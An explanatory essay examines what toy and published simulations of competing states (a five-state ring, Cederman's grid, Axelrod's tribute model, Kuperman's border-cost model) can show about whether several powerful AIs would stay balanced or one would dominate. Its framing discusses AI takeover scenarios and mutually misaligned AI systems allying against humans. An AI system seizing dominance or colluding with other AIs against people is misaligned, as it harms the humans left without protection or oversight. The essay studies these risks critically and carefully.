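# What simple simulations of rival states can and cannot tell us about a world of many competing AIs

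## The question, and how a simulated world of states works

A state-system simulation is a computer model in which artificial states interact by fixed rules over many rounds, so that researchers can see how power comes to be distributed among them. Political scientists have built such models since the 1970s, mainly to study war, alliance and empire. Some people now want to use them to study whether several very powerful AI systems, or several governments and companies that hold such systems, would stay in balance or whether one would come to dominate the rest.

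Polarity, a term from the study of states, is the number of actors with first-rank power. A world with one such actor is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with several is multipolar. Writers on AI have adopted this vocabulary. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The idea also appears in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

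The answer matters most to people who hope that rival AIs would keep one another in check. Their case rests partly on probability. Suppose one advanced AI in five turned out to be friendly, meaning that humans could live with its aims. If a single system takes control, the chance that it is friendly is 20%. If ten systems survive, and each is an independent draw, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A friendly system might then protect people, or people might bargain for a place in a coalition, as small states do.

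Each step is open to dispute. Laboratories share methods and ideas, so their systems may well go wrong together, and if they do, the 89% falls back towards 20%. One friendly system among ten may be too weak to help anyone. Rivals can fight wars in which people are bystanders, or make peace at people's expense. Thane Ruthenis's LessWrong post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* concerns the second possibility, with "mutually-misaligned AGIs" meaning generally capable AI systems whose aims conflict with human aims and with one another's. The hope also rests on a more basic assumption, that several systems survive at all. If rivalry among them tends to end with one winner, no other system will be left to check it.

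### Too few histories

Scholars of international relations have an old answer for states, called balance-of-power theory. It holds that hegemony, in which one actor dominates or absorbs all the others, does not normally happen, because the other leading states see the danger and act against it. This is balancing, in which weaker actors join forces or arm themselves to stop the strongest from dominating.

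Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, point out that scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe and drew their evidence from there. More European evidence can count against the theory, or support it for Europe, but cannot confirm it for any other system. So they gathered eight case studies from elsewhere, including Assyria, ancient India, Warring States China and the rise of Rome. These systems repeatedly ended in hegemony.

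That seriously weakens the idea that balance is the natural state. But the eight studies cover only seven systems, since two of them deal with Rome, and the Greek cities appear in more than one. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, an article on systems of exactly three great powers, rests on only three cases: the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and China again in the sixth. Three cases are too few to give a meaningful percentage for how often three-power systems collapse into one.

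Pepinsky (2005), in *From Agents to Outcomes*, a critical review of simulation, notes that a researcher cannot rerun history with everything the same except for one missing event. A modeller can do this in a simulation as often as she likes, which makes the method appealing. Axelrod (2003), in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, lists another advantage, that a researcher who is short of data can run the program again to get more.

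### Five states on a ring

Pepinsky breaks a simulation down into an environment, agents, rules with their numbers, and time. The example that follows has all of these and very little else. It is a toy model, meaning one that deliberately leaves out most features of the thing it represents. Its figures are invented, and its ring layout comes from Axelrod's *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors* (1995), in which ten actors placed in a circle extort tribute from one another.

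Five states, A, B, C, D and E, sit on a ring in that order, so each has two neighbours (E's are D and A). A has a wealth of 10, B has 6, C has 9, D has 5 and E has 8. Each round, a random draw picks one surviving state to act, with equal chances for all survivors. Three rules determine the rest.

- **Attack.** The chosen state compares itself with the poorer of its two neighbours. If it is at least one and a half times as rich, it attacks. Otherwise it does nothing.
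- **Victory.** The richer side always wins.
- **Gain.** The winner takes the loser's place on the ring and half of the loser's wealth. The war destroys the other half.

In the first of three rounds, the draw picks A. Its neighbours are B with 6 and E with 8, so it considers attacking B, the weaker one. It needs 1.5 × 6 = 9 to attack and has 10, so it attacks, wins and gains 3, which brings it to 13. B is gone, and A now borders C.

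In round 2 the draw picks E, whose poorer neighbour is D with 5. E needs 7.5 and has 8, so it takes D and rises to 10.5.

In round 3 the draw picks A again. Its neighbours are now C with 9 and E with 10.5. A needs 13.5 to attack C and has only 13, so it does not attack.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| After round 1 (A takes B) | 13 | – | 9 | 5 | 8 |
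| After round 2 (E takes D) | 13 | – | 9 | – | 10.5 |
| After round 3 (A does nothing) | 13 | – | 9 | – | 10.5 |

E would also need 13.5 to attack C, which is more than E has, and C is the poorest of the three. No state can attack, whichever one the draw picks next. All three survive permanently because A is half a unit short of what it needs to attack.

The three rules cover one state, its poorer neighbour and the spoils, and none of them sets how many states should be left. Social scientists call such a result an emergent property. Pepinsky explains the term with an engineer who simulates air particles streaming past a winged body. At some speeds the body lifts off, although she wrote no code for lift. The ring is likewise an agent-based model, which gives rules to individual actors and lets the overall pattern arise from their interaction, with no central direction.

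The ring also shows the difference between balancing, which is something states do, and balance, which is an outcome. Its states never form alliances or arm because a neighbour has grown, yet the result was a multipolar world. Kaufman and colleagues make the same distinction for real history. They write that most scholars see the European outcome as roughly balanced but doubt that balancing produced it.

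### Runs, shares and parameters

A run is one play-through of a simulation from a given start. Runs differ because of random events, and in the ring the only random event is the draw. Suppose the draw picks C four times in a row. C takes D and has 11.5, then takes B and has 14.5, then takes E and has 18.5. A still has its original 10, so C needs only 15 to attack it. C absorbs A too and owns the whole ring, an outcome called hegemony. The same rules and starting wealth gave three lasting powers before. C began second in wealth, behind A.

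A single run can mislead, so modellers report the outcome share, the fraction of runs that end in a given outcome. The ring is small enough to calculate these shares exactly by following every order in which the attacks could occur. On average, two runs in nine end with one hegemon, three with a pair of powers, and four with a trio. Larger models have too many possible histories to follow them all, so modellers sample them. Axelrod advises several dozen runs with identical settings, enough to tell typical results from unusual ones.

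A parameter is a number that the modeller must set before a run. The ring's parameters are the five starting wealths, the superiority a state needs before it attacks (1.5) and the share of the loser's wealth that the winner keeps (one half). In Axelrod's tribute model, users set the parameters by changing constants at the top of the code, according to *Tribute README*. In his paper on the model, Axelrod says that his values are "somewhat arbitrary" and that he picked them for convenience.

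Lowering the superiority that the ring's states require from 1.5 to 1.4 is enough, alone, to raise the share of all possible runs that end in hegemony from 2 in 9 (22%) to 25 in 36 (69%). In the run with three survivors, for example, A's 13 is now enough to attack C, since it needs only 12.6, and A goes on to take E as well. Nobody has measured to one decimal place how much superiority a state requires, let alone how much an AI system would.

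### Predicting, explaining, showing that something can happen

People build models like this for quite different reasons, and a model that serves one of them may be useless for another.

Most readers think of prediction as the use of a model. A model predicts if it reliably gives correct answers about things its maker did not already know. Axelrod's example is forecasting interest rates three months ahead. He says a model for this purpose has to be as accurate as possible, which may require complicated assumptions. One can trust such a model once it has a record of correct forecasts. No model of rivalry among advanced AIs has such a record, because no such rivalry has yet played out to the end.

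To explain a past outcome, a modeller looks for rules that reproduce it. The outcome is usually a stylized fact, a broad regularity in the historical record, such as the failure of any one state in modern Europe to absorb the other great powers. Axelrod and Scott Bennett did something similar with a model in which actors sort themselves into the groups that cause each of them the least "stress", and they checked it against the alignments of seventeen European nations. A match makes a mechanism a candidate explanation but does not rule out others. For example, the ring with the 1.5 setting also leaves several powers standing in seven runs out of nine, but that is not enough to conclude that Europe stayed divided because its kings wanted a margin of one half before attacking.

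The remaining use, as an existence proof, is far more modest. An existence proof shows that a set of rules can produce an outcome, but not how likely that outcome is in the world. The best-known example in social science is Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhoods. Families start in random places and move only if fewer than a third of their immediate neighbours are of their own type. Although everybody is fairly tolerant, sharply segregated districts form. The result refutes the argument that segregation can only come from fierce prejudice, but it doesn't show what segregated any actual city. In the same way, the ring refutes the claim that several powers can never last without alliances.

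Axelrod names another scientific use, discovery, which means using simple models to find new relationships and principles. He thinks it is at least as important as prediction or proof. For a forecaster, though, a relationship found in a model is a hypothesis about the world that still needs support from outside the model.

### What a result is worth as evidence

Suppose 69% of runs in a simulation of rival powers end in hegemony. The evidential weight of this result is how far it should change a reasonable person's probability for a claim about AI.

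A result supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the first probability by the second. Multiplying the odds assigned to the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result.

Let the claim be that rivalry among powerful AIs will end in hegemony, and let a reader start at even odds, 1 to 1. Suppose that a modeller would report mostly hegemony with a chance of 60% if the claim is true, and of 50% if it is false. Then:

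1/1 × 0.60/0.50 = 1.2, or odds of 6 to 5, or a probability of about 55%.

The reader has moved from 50% to 55%. If the chances had been 80% and 10%, the ratio would have been 8 and the reader would have ended at 89%.

The 69% does not enter this sum, because it is the chance of hegemony *given those rules and those numbers* and would be the same whatever the future of AI held. The sum needs the chance that a modeller would have ended up with such rules and numbers if the claim were true, and the chance that she would have done so if it were false. On the ring, the result depended on the choice between 1.4 and 1.5. If she picked 1.4 because it was a handy figure, she would have picked it in either case. The ratio of the two chances is then 1, and the reader should stay at 50%. Pepinsky makes a related complaint about the field at large, that the data from a simulation reflect the theory that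 went into it and so cannot serve as an empirical test of that theory.

The ratio can also be extreme. If several powers could never last without alliances, whatever the rules, the run with three survivors would have had zero chance of occurring, so that one run disproves the claim. For claims about what will probably happen, a simulation gives a ratio well away from 1 only if its rules and numbers are based partly on something in the world, such as measurements of how real rivals behave.

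## What simulations of invented worlds have found

The five-state ring ended with one, two or three powers, depending on the order in which the draw picked its states. Since the 1970s researchers have built similar but much larger worlds, with hundreds of territories, luck in battle and sometimes alliances. For the models below, they invented the map, the starting resources and the rules of war, using no historical data, then ran the program to see which states were left.

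Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka were among the first to simulate invented states. In *Machiavelli in Machina*, a chapter published in 1977, they had artificial states fight over territory on a board of hexagons, as in a war game. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll developed the design in a program called EARTH. Their 1990 book *Exploring Realpolitik* uses the program to examine what theorists of power politics claim about realpolitik, the pursuit of power without regard to ideals. In 1994 they studied how collective security, an arrangement in which all states promise to resist any aggressor, affects the survival of states. Axelrod, whose own model comes up below, notes that the conquest of territory is the main force in their model.

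Estimates of how often such a model produces each outcome become more precise with more runs. If seven runs out of ten end in hegemony, the true share under those rules could plausibly be between about 35% and 93%. If 140 out of 200 do, the range narrows to between about 63% and 76%.

### Why stronger defences helped the empires

Realists in international relations, who explain politics by the struggle of states for power and security, think defensive alliances and defence dominance are stabilizing. In a defensive alliance, states help each other against an attacker. Under defence dominance, holding territory is easier than taking it. Both should make it harder for a state to build an empire.

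Lars-Erik Cederman tested this belief in his 1997 book *Emergent Actors in World Politics*. David Lazer's 2001 review in a simulation journal describes the book's world as a grid of 20 by 20 small states, some of them predators and the rest status quo states. In each period, every state gets a random amount of resources for attack and defence. A predator attacks a neighbour if its total resources exceed the neighbour's by a given ratio, and conquers it if its local resources exceed the defender's by a given ratio. Cederman could change the rules for deciding on war and for winning it, rerun the simulation, and see how the probability of each outcome changed.

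Cederman started with hundreds of tiny states because he wanted great powers to emerge from the simulation, whereas most theories assume them. His later paper, *Endogenizing geopolitical boundaries with agent-based modeling* (2002), argued that it is sensible to assume fixed actors while borders are stable, but not at moments like the end of the Cold War, when the actors themselves change.

In this world, defensive alliances and defence dominance made hegemony more likely. They slowed the growth of every predator, as realists would expect. But a predator that did reach a critical size faced no other large empire, because the same defences had kept its potential rivals small, and it could then absorb the rest of the grid.

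An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are ten predators, and one has just become large enough to break through any alliance of small states. The outcome now depends on whether any of the other nine has also become large. If growth is easy and each of the nine has an even chance of having grown large, the probability that the leader faces no large rival is 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%. If strong defences have cut each one's chance to 5%, the probability is 0.95⁹, or about 63%.

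The same defences also make it less likely that any predator breaks out, so the argument alone doesn't show which effect is larger. On the ring, a higher threshold for attacking made hegemony much rarer, as realists expect. The results probably differ because the ring can freeze permanently, whereas Cederman's states draw new resources every period. A lucky draw for a predator can break a stalemate among them, and then it matters a great deal whether another big state is nearby.

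Lazer finds the result elegant and "fairly compelling after the fact". He thinks it is strong evidence against the realists who follow Kenneth Waltz, and weaker evidence against an older group, including Robert Gilpin and E. H. Carr, who see the world as a hierarchy in which great powers fight over the rules of the system. He also has two doubts about how widely the result applies.

One doubt is that Waltz's followers are concerned with a world that already consists of a few great powers, like that of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, while Cederman's simulated world starts with many small states. Alliances might have different effects once half a dozen large states face each other and none can grow rapidly without opposition. Lazer suggests checking whether the finding holds in the simulated histories where a small number of great powers did emerge. This is the more important doubt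 for AI, because most AI scenarios start with a few leading systems, or a few governments and companies that own them.

Lazer's other doubt concerns limits to expansion. Real empires run into mountains, seas and peoples who resist foreign rule, and he cites the formation of the German and Italian states as cases where such boundaries were obvious. Cederman partly addressed this objection with a variant of the model in which large states extract fewer resources per unit of size than small ones, so conquest brings diminishing returns. But the variant still has no physical or ethnic geography. It applies the same penalty for size everywhere, so it can't represent a mountain range that stops one empire and shelters another.

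The economists Levine and Modica give some support to this doubt. In their mathematical, evolutionary theory of the rise of hegemony, hegemony prevails less of the time as outside influence on a region grows. They use this result to explain the historical exceptions to hegemony, and cite England's size relative to continental Europe.

Lazer also points out an assumption hidden in the code. Each square on Cederman's grid produces its own random quantity of resources, and a state's income is the sum over its squares. Independent fluctuations tend to cancel out when added, so the fluctuations in a 100-square state's income are, as a proportion of that income, a tenth the size of a single square's. A standoff between two large predators is therefore more stable than one between two small predators with the same ratio of strength. Lazer asks whether this affects the results, without claiming that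 it is false of real states. He adds that Cederman did more than was customary at the time to test alternative versions of the model.

### One survivor in most runs

Cederman returned to invented worlds in *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011), a study of why states are so often overconfident about war. The simulation was not designed to measure how many powers survive, but the paper gives its full rules and reports how most runs ended.

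The world is a grid of 30 by 30 provinces, divided at the start among 50 states, each with a capital. In every round, a state collects one unit of resources from each of its provinces. It then estimates its chance of defeating each neighbour and attacks the one it is most likely to defeat, provided that chance exceeds a threshold, normally 50%. States fighting several wars divide their resources among them. The side that commits more resources to a fight is more likely, but not certain, to win, and the winner takes one province. If a state loses its capital, or some of its land is cut off, the affected provinces become independent.

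Each state also multiplies its own strength by a confidence factor when deciding whether to attack. An unbiased state has a factor of 1. All states see the strength of others correctly, and the outcome of a war depends only on real resources.

Overconfident states can survive even though they start wars they should lose, because two of them may attack the same victim at once. Take a state with 10 units and a confidence factor of 1.5, next to a state with 12. It believes it has the strength of 15 units and attacks, although the odds are against it. If another overconfident neighbour with 10 units attacks the same victim in the same round, the victim must split its 12 units into two groups of 6, and each attacker is stronger on its own front. The two attackers pick the same target because it is the weakest state nearby. Johnson and colleagues call the result an offensive alliance that emerges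 without cooperation.

They ran the simulation 200 times. A run stopped when only one state was left, or after 50 rounds without fighting. In the majority of runs, one state was left. Moderately overconfident states came to dominate, and this held up when the researchers changed the size of the grid, the decisiveness of war and the initial number of states. (Extremely confident states did badly.)

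In this world, growth makes further growth easier. Every province adds a full unit of income, however far it lies from the capital, and more income improves a state's odds in the next war. Costs do not rise as a state grows. States that lose their capitals break up, which counteracts this growth, but in most runs a single state still won.

Whether overconfidence or underconfidence helps a state depends on how large an advantage states require before they attack. If they require a large one, unbiased and underconfident states pass up wars they would probably have won, while overconfident states fight those wars, grow, and tend to end up dominating the world. If states are willing to attack at poor odds, underconfident ones do better because their caution keeps them out of hopeless wars, and the researchers expect the resulting world to be unusually peaceful.

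The model has no defensive alliances, though Johnson and colleagues accept that these could protect weak states and reduce the advantage of overconfident ones. They left alliances out because defenders would have to coordinate, trust one another's promises and deal with members who let others do the fighting, whereas attackers can converge on a weak state without doing any of this.

### Tribute instead of conquest

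Axelrod's tribute model, from which the ring took its layout, has no conquest, so none of its ten actors can lose its territory or disappear. Hegemony in this model can only mean that one actor holds most of the wealth, not that it has absorbed the others.

Each actor starts with wealth drawn at random between 300 and 500. In each simulated year the program picks three actors, one after another, and each may demand a tribute of 250 from a neighbour, or everything the neighbour has if that is less. A target that refuses must fight, and then each side loses an amount equal to a quarter of the other side's wealth. At the end of the year everyone gains 20.

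Actors follow rules of thumb. The actor making a demand looks for a target that is weak but still able to pay. It scores each candidate by dividing the gap between their wealth by its own wealth, then multiplying by what the candidate could pay. It makes its demand of the candidate with the highest score, or of no one if every candidate is at least as rich as itself. The target fights if fighting would cost it less than paying.

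For example, an actor with 500 has neighbours with 400 and 300, and nobody else interferes. The neighbour with 400 scores 0.2 × 250 = 50 and the one with 300 scores 0.4 × 250 = 100, so the actor demands payment from the poorer one. Paying would cost the target 250 and fighting only 125, so it fights.

| | Demander | Target | What the target does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, before the demand | 500 | 300 | Fights (loses 125; paying would cost 250) |
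| Year 2, before the demand | 445 | 195 | Fights (loses 111; paying would cost 195) |
| Year 3, before the demand | 416 | 104 | Pays all it has |
| After the year-3 payment | 520 | 0 | |

As long as a target has 250 or more, it pays only a demander worth at least 1,000, which is twice the most that any actor can start with. The early years of a run are therefore full of fights. These wars weaken both sides, but the target suffers more, and by the third year of a war another fight would cost it everything it has left. In Axelrod's first run, for example, actor 4 fought actor 5 in year 9 and paid in year 10.

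Alliances grow out of these encounters. Each actor has a level of commitment to every other, which begins at zero and moves in steps of 10 percentage points. It rises between two actors when one pays tribute to the other or when they fight on the same side, and it falls when they fight on opposite sides. When two actors go to war, others join the side to which they are more committed, and an actor that is 20% committed contributes 20% of its wealth. Actors can make demands beyond their immediate neighbours only if everyone in between joins them, so actor 5 needs the support of 6 and 7 to make a demand on actor 8.

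Axelrod ran five 1,000-year histories with the same rules and parameters, and only the starting wealths and the order of play differed. The first produced three wealthy actors, then a collapse near the end in which wars destroyed more than three-quarters of the world's wealth. The second had four wealthy actors, no fights after year 200 and steady growth. The third had two wealthy actors, fights at irregular intervals and several moderate declines. The other two had different combinations of these features. Across all five, 14 of the 50 actors ended with wealth above 10,000, and half of those had started with less than average wealth. A rich actor is a tempting target, and it may also pick fights it would have done better to avoid.

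Nor did the model settle down when he extended runs to 10,000 years. Big wars kept recurring and strong actors rose and fell.

Alliances caused the collapse in the first history. In year 911 actor 10 made a demand on actor 9, and the resulting war drew in the whole circle, with actors 5 to 9 on one side and the rest on the other. Actor 5 was the richest but had only a 10% commitment to 9, so it lost little. But fighting on the same side raised its commitment, and in the next war it sent 20%. Five more general wars followed between 915 and 918. Each drew in larger forces, and the strongest actors on both sides lost the most. Axelrod compares this to "imperial overstretch", the historian Paul Kennedy's term for great powers' excessive commitments. Actor 5's weaker allies pulled it into their quarrels. This checks the strongest actor, but it isn't balancing, in which the other actors would have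 united against actor 5 because it was too powerful.

The five histories show several rich actors side by side, but they are weak evidence about polarity. Five runs are far fewer than the several dozen Axelrod later recommended. One history took 23 seconds to run on his Macintosh, but he reports that analysing a run could take days or weeks. The model also cannot eliminate actors, so a weak one always has a chance to recover. In the third history, an actor grew rich within the sphere of a stronger one because it escaped demands for long enough.

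In one of Axelrod's variants, every actor can make demands on every other, as if all had sea power, and a single actor tends to dominate. On the circle, a strong actor must first win over the actors between itself and a distant target, but with unlimited reach it can choose the most profitable victim anywhere. Axelrod presumes that a two-dimensional map, where each actor has more neighbours than on a circle, would produce an intermediate level of dominance. In another variant, actors ignore wealth when making demands and every target fights. The circle then divides into two camps, one of which holds nearly all the wealth.

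The sea-power variant matters most for forecasts about AI, because distance is a much weaker barrier to software than to armies. But Axelrod describes it in two sentences and doesn't report the number of runs or the size of the winner's lead.

### A cost of size

In all the models so far except Cederman's variant with diminishing returns, little stops a state that keeps winning. *A model for the emergence of geopolitical division* (Kuperman, 2010) focuses on the drawbacks of size. Kuperman, a physicist, started from an earlier model by Marc Artzrouni and John Komlos that traced the borders of Europe from AD 500 to 1800. His simulation begins with 400 identical states of nine cells each, fighting on a plain grid of 60 by 60 cells. States can grow, shrink and vanish, but they cannot split or form alliances.

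As a baseline, he let chance alone decide every fight, so a large country had no better odds than a small one. Still, the number of countries fell quickly to around ten, then more slowly, until one country owned the whole map. Vanished countries never come back, so if the fighting continues, the number keeps falling until only one is left.

Then Kuperman made the outcome of a fight depend on military power, which rises with a state's area but falls with the burden of defending its borders. In the simplest version the formula is

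P = A / (δ + e^(γF + β)),

where P is power, A is the number of cells a state owns, F is the number of those cells that lie on its border, and δ, β and γ are parameters. The exponential term grows slowly at first and then very fast, so that a state gains strength by expanding up to some critical size and loses it afterwards.

With δ and β both set to 1 and γ to 0.05, a value chosen here only for illustration, a square state 5 cells wide has 25 cells, 16 of them on its border, and a power of 3.5. A state 10 cells wide has four times the area and a power of 5.7. But a state 20 cells wide, with 400 cells and 76 on the border, has a power of only 3.3, slightly less than the smallest state, which has a sixteenth of its area. Because the stronger side does not always win in this model, the smallest and largest states would fight on nearly equal terms.

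With this rule in place, the number of countries fell at first and then levelled off with several remaining. It stayed constant for at least 50,000 time steps, ten times as long as it had taken to level off. Countries kept fighting and borders kept shifting, but hardly any of this changed the overall picture.

The parameter γ, which measures how fast the burden of a long border grows, determines how many countries survive. Kuperman shows that the critical radius of a state is inversely proportional to γ. If γ doubles, the critical radius halves, the typical country has a quarter of the area, and four times as many fit on the map. In the simulations, the number of countries did rise with the square of γ. In a second version, each state has a fixed capital and the burden depends on how far its borders lie from it. Doubling γ then gives only about 1.6 times as many countries. The model thus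 gives no independent reason to expect five survivors rather than fifty, because the number depends on γ. The next section discusses whether anyone can justify a particular value of γ.

The size limit does not guarantee a multipolar world either. In the version without capitals, country sizes swung widely, and some countries were at times six times as large as others. Kuperman notes that strong enough swings can still end in a single country. With capitals, the sizes settled down and differed less. He calls the surviving arrangement metastable, meaning it persists under ordinary disturbances but could give way to a large one.

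### Where the models agree

The table leaves out the hexagon models and lists, for the others, the rules that moved the result one way or the other.

| Model | Towards one dominant power | Towards several powers |
|---|---|---|
| Cederman's grid, as Lazer describes it | Defensive alliances and defence dominance, which keep rivals small | Conditions in which several predators grow large together and block one another |
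| Johnson and colleagues | Full income from every province; victims that must defend several fronts | Break-up of states that lose their capital, though one state still won most runs |
| Axelrod | Every actor can reach every other | Reach limited by neighbours; no conquest; allies that drag the strongest into wars |
| Kuperman | Fights decided by chance alone; large swings in size | Power that falls once a state is overextended |

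The most consistent finding is that one state usually ends up alone if states can eliminate one another and winning brings no growing burden. This happened in most of the runs by Johnson and colleagues, and Kuperman's baseline shows that it can happen even when stronger states have no advantage. Where several powers did last, some rule limited how large a state could usefully become or how far it could reach.

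The simulations agree much less about alliances. Cederman's model is the only one in the table that includes alliances formed for defence, and they made a hegemon more likely. In Axelrod's model, alliances helped to ruin the strongest actor in one run out of five. Kuperman's map stayed divided without any alliances. None of these results depends on balancing, in which weaker states ally against a stronger one. Axelrod's actors choose sides by past association, regardless of who is strongest.

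Johnson and colleagues, by contrast, expected defensive alliances in their own world to protect the weak. Both could be right at different stages of the same history. An alliance may well save small states from a predator of moderate size, but those states may be too small to resist the one predator that gets through.

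## How much depends on numbers and rules nobody can check

Axelrod called his numbers "somewhat arbitrary", and the size of the tribute is a good example. In a note he admits that the fixed maximum of 250 is arbitrary and explains that it saves the actors from working out how much to demand. But the figure matters, because with a demand of 250, targets at the start pay only a demander worth at least 1,000, and nobody is that rich. With a demand of 100, a demander would need only 400, which is the middle of the range of starting wealth, so about half the actors could collect from a poorer neighbour in the first year without a fight. The alliances would probably differ too, since they grow partly out of payments. Axelrod reports no run with a smaller demand.

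### Numbers, rules and shapes

Modellers choose numbers, such as the size of a tribute or the superiority a state needs before it attacks. They also choose rules, such as who may attack whom and in what order states move, and the shape of the world, which may be a line, a ring or a grid, with or without edges. Usually they have nothing to check these choices against.

The five-state ring is small enough to show the effect of each feature. The table gives the exact chance of each ending when one feature changes and the rest stay the same.

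| Version | One power left | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ring | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Number: states attack at 1.4 times a neighbour's wealth instead of 1.5 | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Rule: the richest state able to attack always moves first | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Rule: the poorest state able to attack always moves first | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shape: no border between A and E, so the ring becomes a line | 17% | 0% | 83% |

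The order of moves has the largest effect. If the richest state moves first, A takes B, then E, D and C. If the poorest state able to attack moves first, E takes D and C takes B. That leaves A with 10, C with 12 and E with 10.5, too close for anyone to attack. Either rule is easy to defend, because strong states have more freedom to start wars and weak ones may have more need to.

Sometimes the choice of how to arrange the actors removes one arbitrary feature and adds another. Axelrod first placed his ten actors on a line, then joined its ends into a circle so that no actor would be special just for being at the end. But some real states are at the end of a line, with a sea or a desert behind them, and the table shows that this position can matter.

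Researchers could try to estimate Kuperman's γ, the burden of long borders, from military budgets and the lengths of real borders. The estimate would have to be good, because the number of surviving countries rises with the square of γ. If γ were off by a factor of three, the number of survivors would be off by a factor of nine, the difference between five countries and forty-five. There may also be no real quantity that γ measures. In *Simulating the end of the world*, a 2023 Existential Crunch essay on models of societal collapse, F. U. Jehn warns that parameters often fail to correspond to the real processes their names suggest. Researchers can notice this when they compare several of a model's outputs with data and find that improving one makes another worse. They have no such data for a model of rival AIs.

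### Pepinsky's objections

Pepinsky examined the same kinds of choice in published simulations of world politics. He first objects that only states act in the simulations he reviewed, though he credits Stuart Bremer with a model that allows for domestic politics. Many scholars think that companies, ethnic groups, ministries and individual leaders also shape international politics, and that including them would bring in different causes, not just more detail. Anyone simulating AI rivalry would also have to choose the actors before writing any rules. The actors could be AI systems, the companies that run them or the governments that regulate them, and these may want different things.

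Pepinsky also criticized the rule that only neighbours fight. He noted that Cederman kept this rule in a 2003 model despite having cited research showing that states go to war with an ally's enemy more often than with a neighbour. He also objected that most simulated worlds are flat and have edges, unlike the real one. He knew of little or no work on whether this matters, and suggested rerunning existing models on a sphere or some other surface without a boundary.

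Johnson and colleagues later ran a test of this kind, comparing a grid with edges to a continuous surface. Moderately overconfident states did best on both. That answers Pepinsky for one result of one model, but the result concerns which states do well, not how many survive.

Pepinsky's objection to the numbers is the most damaging. There is no agreed limit on how sensitive a model's results may be to its settings. On the ring, changing the attack threshold by 0.1 more than triples the share of runs that end in hegemony. Most people would call that fragile. A modeller may also adjust the settings until the output looks right. If a simulation produces a world without war, for example, she may conclude that a parameter is wrong, change it and run the program again. He argues that it is then almost impossible to judge whether the model explains anything.

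Suppose each setting of a simulation independently has a 5% chance of resembling history by luck. A modeller who tries twenty settings then has a 64% chance of finding at least one false match, compared with 5% for a modeller who tries only one. Readers who see only the final version cannot tell how many she tried.

Pepinsky's engineer can set most of the rules and numbers in her wing simulation before she looks at the result, because she knows from physics how air molecules behave. Scholars of world politics have no comparable body of knowledge.

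### Cederman's defence and a human Game of Life

Cederman raised this problem before Pepinsky did. In his 1997 book he called parameter sensitivity the most serious threat to his kind of research, though he thought modellers could limit the damage. He also defended changing the parameters as a source of "heuristic insights". By varying a number and watching the outcome change, a modeller learns under which conditions a claim holds and may find a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Cederman's finding that defensive alliances can help an empire is a good example.

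Such insights help a forecaster much less, because she needs to know which conditions will hold and cannot learn that by varying the parameters. Pepinsky grants that simulations have value as a heuristic, but warns against "confusing analogy with analysis".

In a review of Cederman's book, Lazer illustrated a related worry with a story from a summer school of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems. He watched Christopher Langton, a founder of artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in computers), try to play the Game of Life with people. In this game, invented by the mathematician John Conway, each square of a grid is on or off, and switches according to how many of its neighbours are on. Some starting positions produce intriguing patterns, which Langton tried to film with students arranged in a 10 by 10 grid. Somebody always made a mistake, the patterns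 fell apart, and he gave up after almost an hour.

Even careful students can produce this result. If each of 100 people makes a mistake 1% of the time, the whole grid has about a 37% chance of getting a single step right and about a 0.004% chance of getting ten steps in a row right.

Lazer argued that a seemingly unimportant change may greatly alter what a model does, so he asked for much broader tests. Nobody can try every setting of a model with continuous parameters, because there are infinitely many, but a modeller can sample a large number. If she claims that increasing x will increase y, she should check that this holds across the sample. Lazer expected this work to become easier because computers would be 100 times faster in ten years. He also noted that Cederman himself had warned readers against too much confidence in the results.

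### Three shares from one model

A modeller who samples a broad range of values still has to decide how to spread them over that range, and her results can depend on that choice. In an invented model, hegemony emerges whenever the attack threshold is below 2, and never otherwise. Nobody knows the right threshold, so she tries values from 1 to 10. The share of runs that end in hegemony then depends on how many of those values she puts below 2.

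A modeller could spread the thresholds evenly. Because a threshold is a ratio, though, it's often more natural to treat a step from 1 to 2 as equal to a step from 4 to 8, which means spreading the logarithm evenly. She could also write the same rule as a fraction, so that a state attacks if its neighbour's wealth is at most that fraction of its own. A threshold of 2 then becomes 0.5, and the full range of 1 to 10 becomes 1 to 0.1. Spreading the fraction evenly means spreading the reciprocal of the threshold evenly.

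| What the modeller spreads evenly | Calculation | Runs ending in hegemony |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | (2 − 1) / (10 − 1) | 11% |
| Its logarithm | log 2 / log 10 | 30% |
| Its reciprocal | (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.1) | 56% |

All three rows use the same model, which always switches from hegemony to several powers at 2. Only the sampling differs. If the modeller extended the range to 100, the shares would be 1%, 15% and 51%.

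An outcome's share of the runs is therefore its probability in the real world only if the model is right and the modeller drew each setting as often as it is likely to occur in reality. To do that, she would need to know something about real thresholds. She can safely report that hegemony occurs at thresholds below 2, because that boundary does not depend on how she sampled.

For *Meta-Analysis of Social Models* (2019), Köhler-Bußmeier and Störmer worked from a paper copy of almost all the original Pascal code for Cederman's model. Störmer rewrote the program from scratch in Python, with thirteen numbers that a user can change, including how superior a predator must be to attack and to win, the share of states that are predators, the cost of battle and the tax that provinces pay. The researchers drew 110 settings at random from ranges they considered reasonable and ran the model ten times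 with each.

In about 75% of the simulations, the number of states stayed the same or fell only slightly, so hardly any empires formed. Köhler-Bußmeier and Störmer write that empires are unlikely to arise, assuming all the settings are equally likely. Since real history is full of empires, either the real world has unusual settings or the settings are not equally likely.

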